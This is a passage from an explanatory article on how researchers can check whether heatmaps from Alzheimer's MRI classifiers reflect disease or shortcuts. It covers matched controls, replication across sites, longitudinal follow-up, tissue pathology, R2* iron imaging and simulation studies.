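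OSCAR also requires someone to name the suspected attribute, have labels for it and assemble a reasonably balanced training set, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody thought of. The same design should work for the type of scanner or the hospital.

A high correlation also cannot show that a region is irrelevant to the disease. In this experiment, we know that sex was a shortcut because the researchers built it in. In ordinary data, a region that differs between men and women may also be one that Alzheimer's damages. Achara and colleagues describe the correlations as evidence of alignment with the attribute network rather than proof that all of that alignment comes from a shortcut.

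### Evidence from outside the map

To support a claim about disease, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the heatmap. The simplest way to get it is to measure the highlighted region, for example by comparing amygdala volume between patients and controls. Ideally, they would choose the region using maps from one set of people and measure it in another, because testing many regions in the same people will turn up some differences by chance. If patients and controls don't differ on the measurement, the network may still be using texture or a combination of regions, but it may also be using a suppressor or an artefact.

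The controls need to match the patients in age, sex, scanner and head size. Where matching isn't possible, researchers can adjust the scans statistically, as Dyrba and colleagues did. They estimated their adjustment only from healthy people in the training sample. Because the adjustment is linear, it would only partly remove nonlinear effects, such as an effect of age that speeds up late in life.

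Results should also hold on other scanners and in other countries. In the dementia project with the control maps, the area under the curve ranged from 0.67 to almost 1 depending on the site, which is not apparent from the overall figure of 0.91. Results that hold in new cohorts can still reflect an artefact. Dyrba and colleagues processed all four of their samples with the same software, so an error introduced by that software could appear in every one of them. An independent replication should use different processing as well as different participants.

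Following people over time can show whether a map contains information about the course of the disease. The dementia project tried this with 1,138 people who had mild cognitive impairment. The network's score alone predicted dementia within five years with an area under the curve of 0.889, and adding a summary of the heatmaps raised this to 0.903. The maps helped slightly, but nearly all of the useful information was already in the score.

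Tissue provides the most direct evidence of disease. The review *Machine Learning and Novel Biomarkers for the Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* describes work by Qiu and colleagues, who trained a network on 417 ADNI participants and tested it on three other cohorts. The regions the network linked to high risk closely matched the damage found after death. This is stronger evidence than agreement with other MRI studies, which may share the same processing errors. The evidence would be most convincing if the map from each person's scan predicted where a pathologist later found the most damage in that person's brain.

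On T1-weighted scans, Tinauer and colleagues could not tell whether the relevance near the ventricles came from shrinkage, white matter damage, iron or deposits of contrast agent. They propose comparing heatmaps with R2\*, which measures how fast the MRI signal fades and can be obtained in living patients. Iron makes the signal fade faster, and Alzheimer's patients often have more iron in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. If relevance there rises with R2\* among people whose basal ganglia have the same volume, iron is a better explanation than shrinkage.

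A network trained directly on R2\* images would allow a sharper test, but an ordinary heatmap would still mix the network's features. One filter might respond to iron in the basal ganglia and another to the edge of the ventricles next to them. Concept Relevance Propagation, an extension of LRP that Hofmann and colleagues recommend for future work, can produce a separate map for each learned feature by passing relevance back through one chosen filter at a time. Researchers could then check which maps follow the measured iron and which follow the volume.

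The last step would be to change one property at a time. Tinauer and colleagues suggest simulated brains with adjustable tissue values and shrinkage. Raising R2\* in the basal ganglia while keeping their shape fixed would show whether the network responds to iron, and shrinking them at a constant R2\* would show whether it responds to volume. Even if the network responds to iron, tissue studies and long-term follow-up would be needed to determine whether the iron contributes to the disease or only accompanies it, since the network would give the same score either way.
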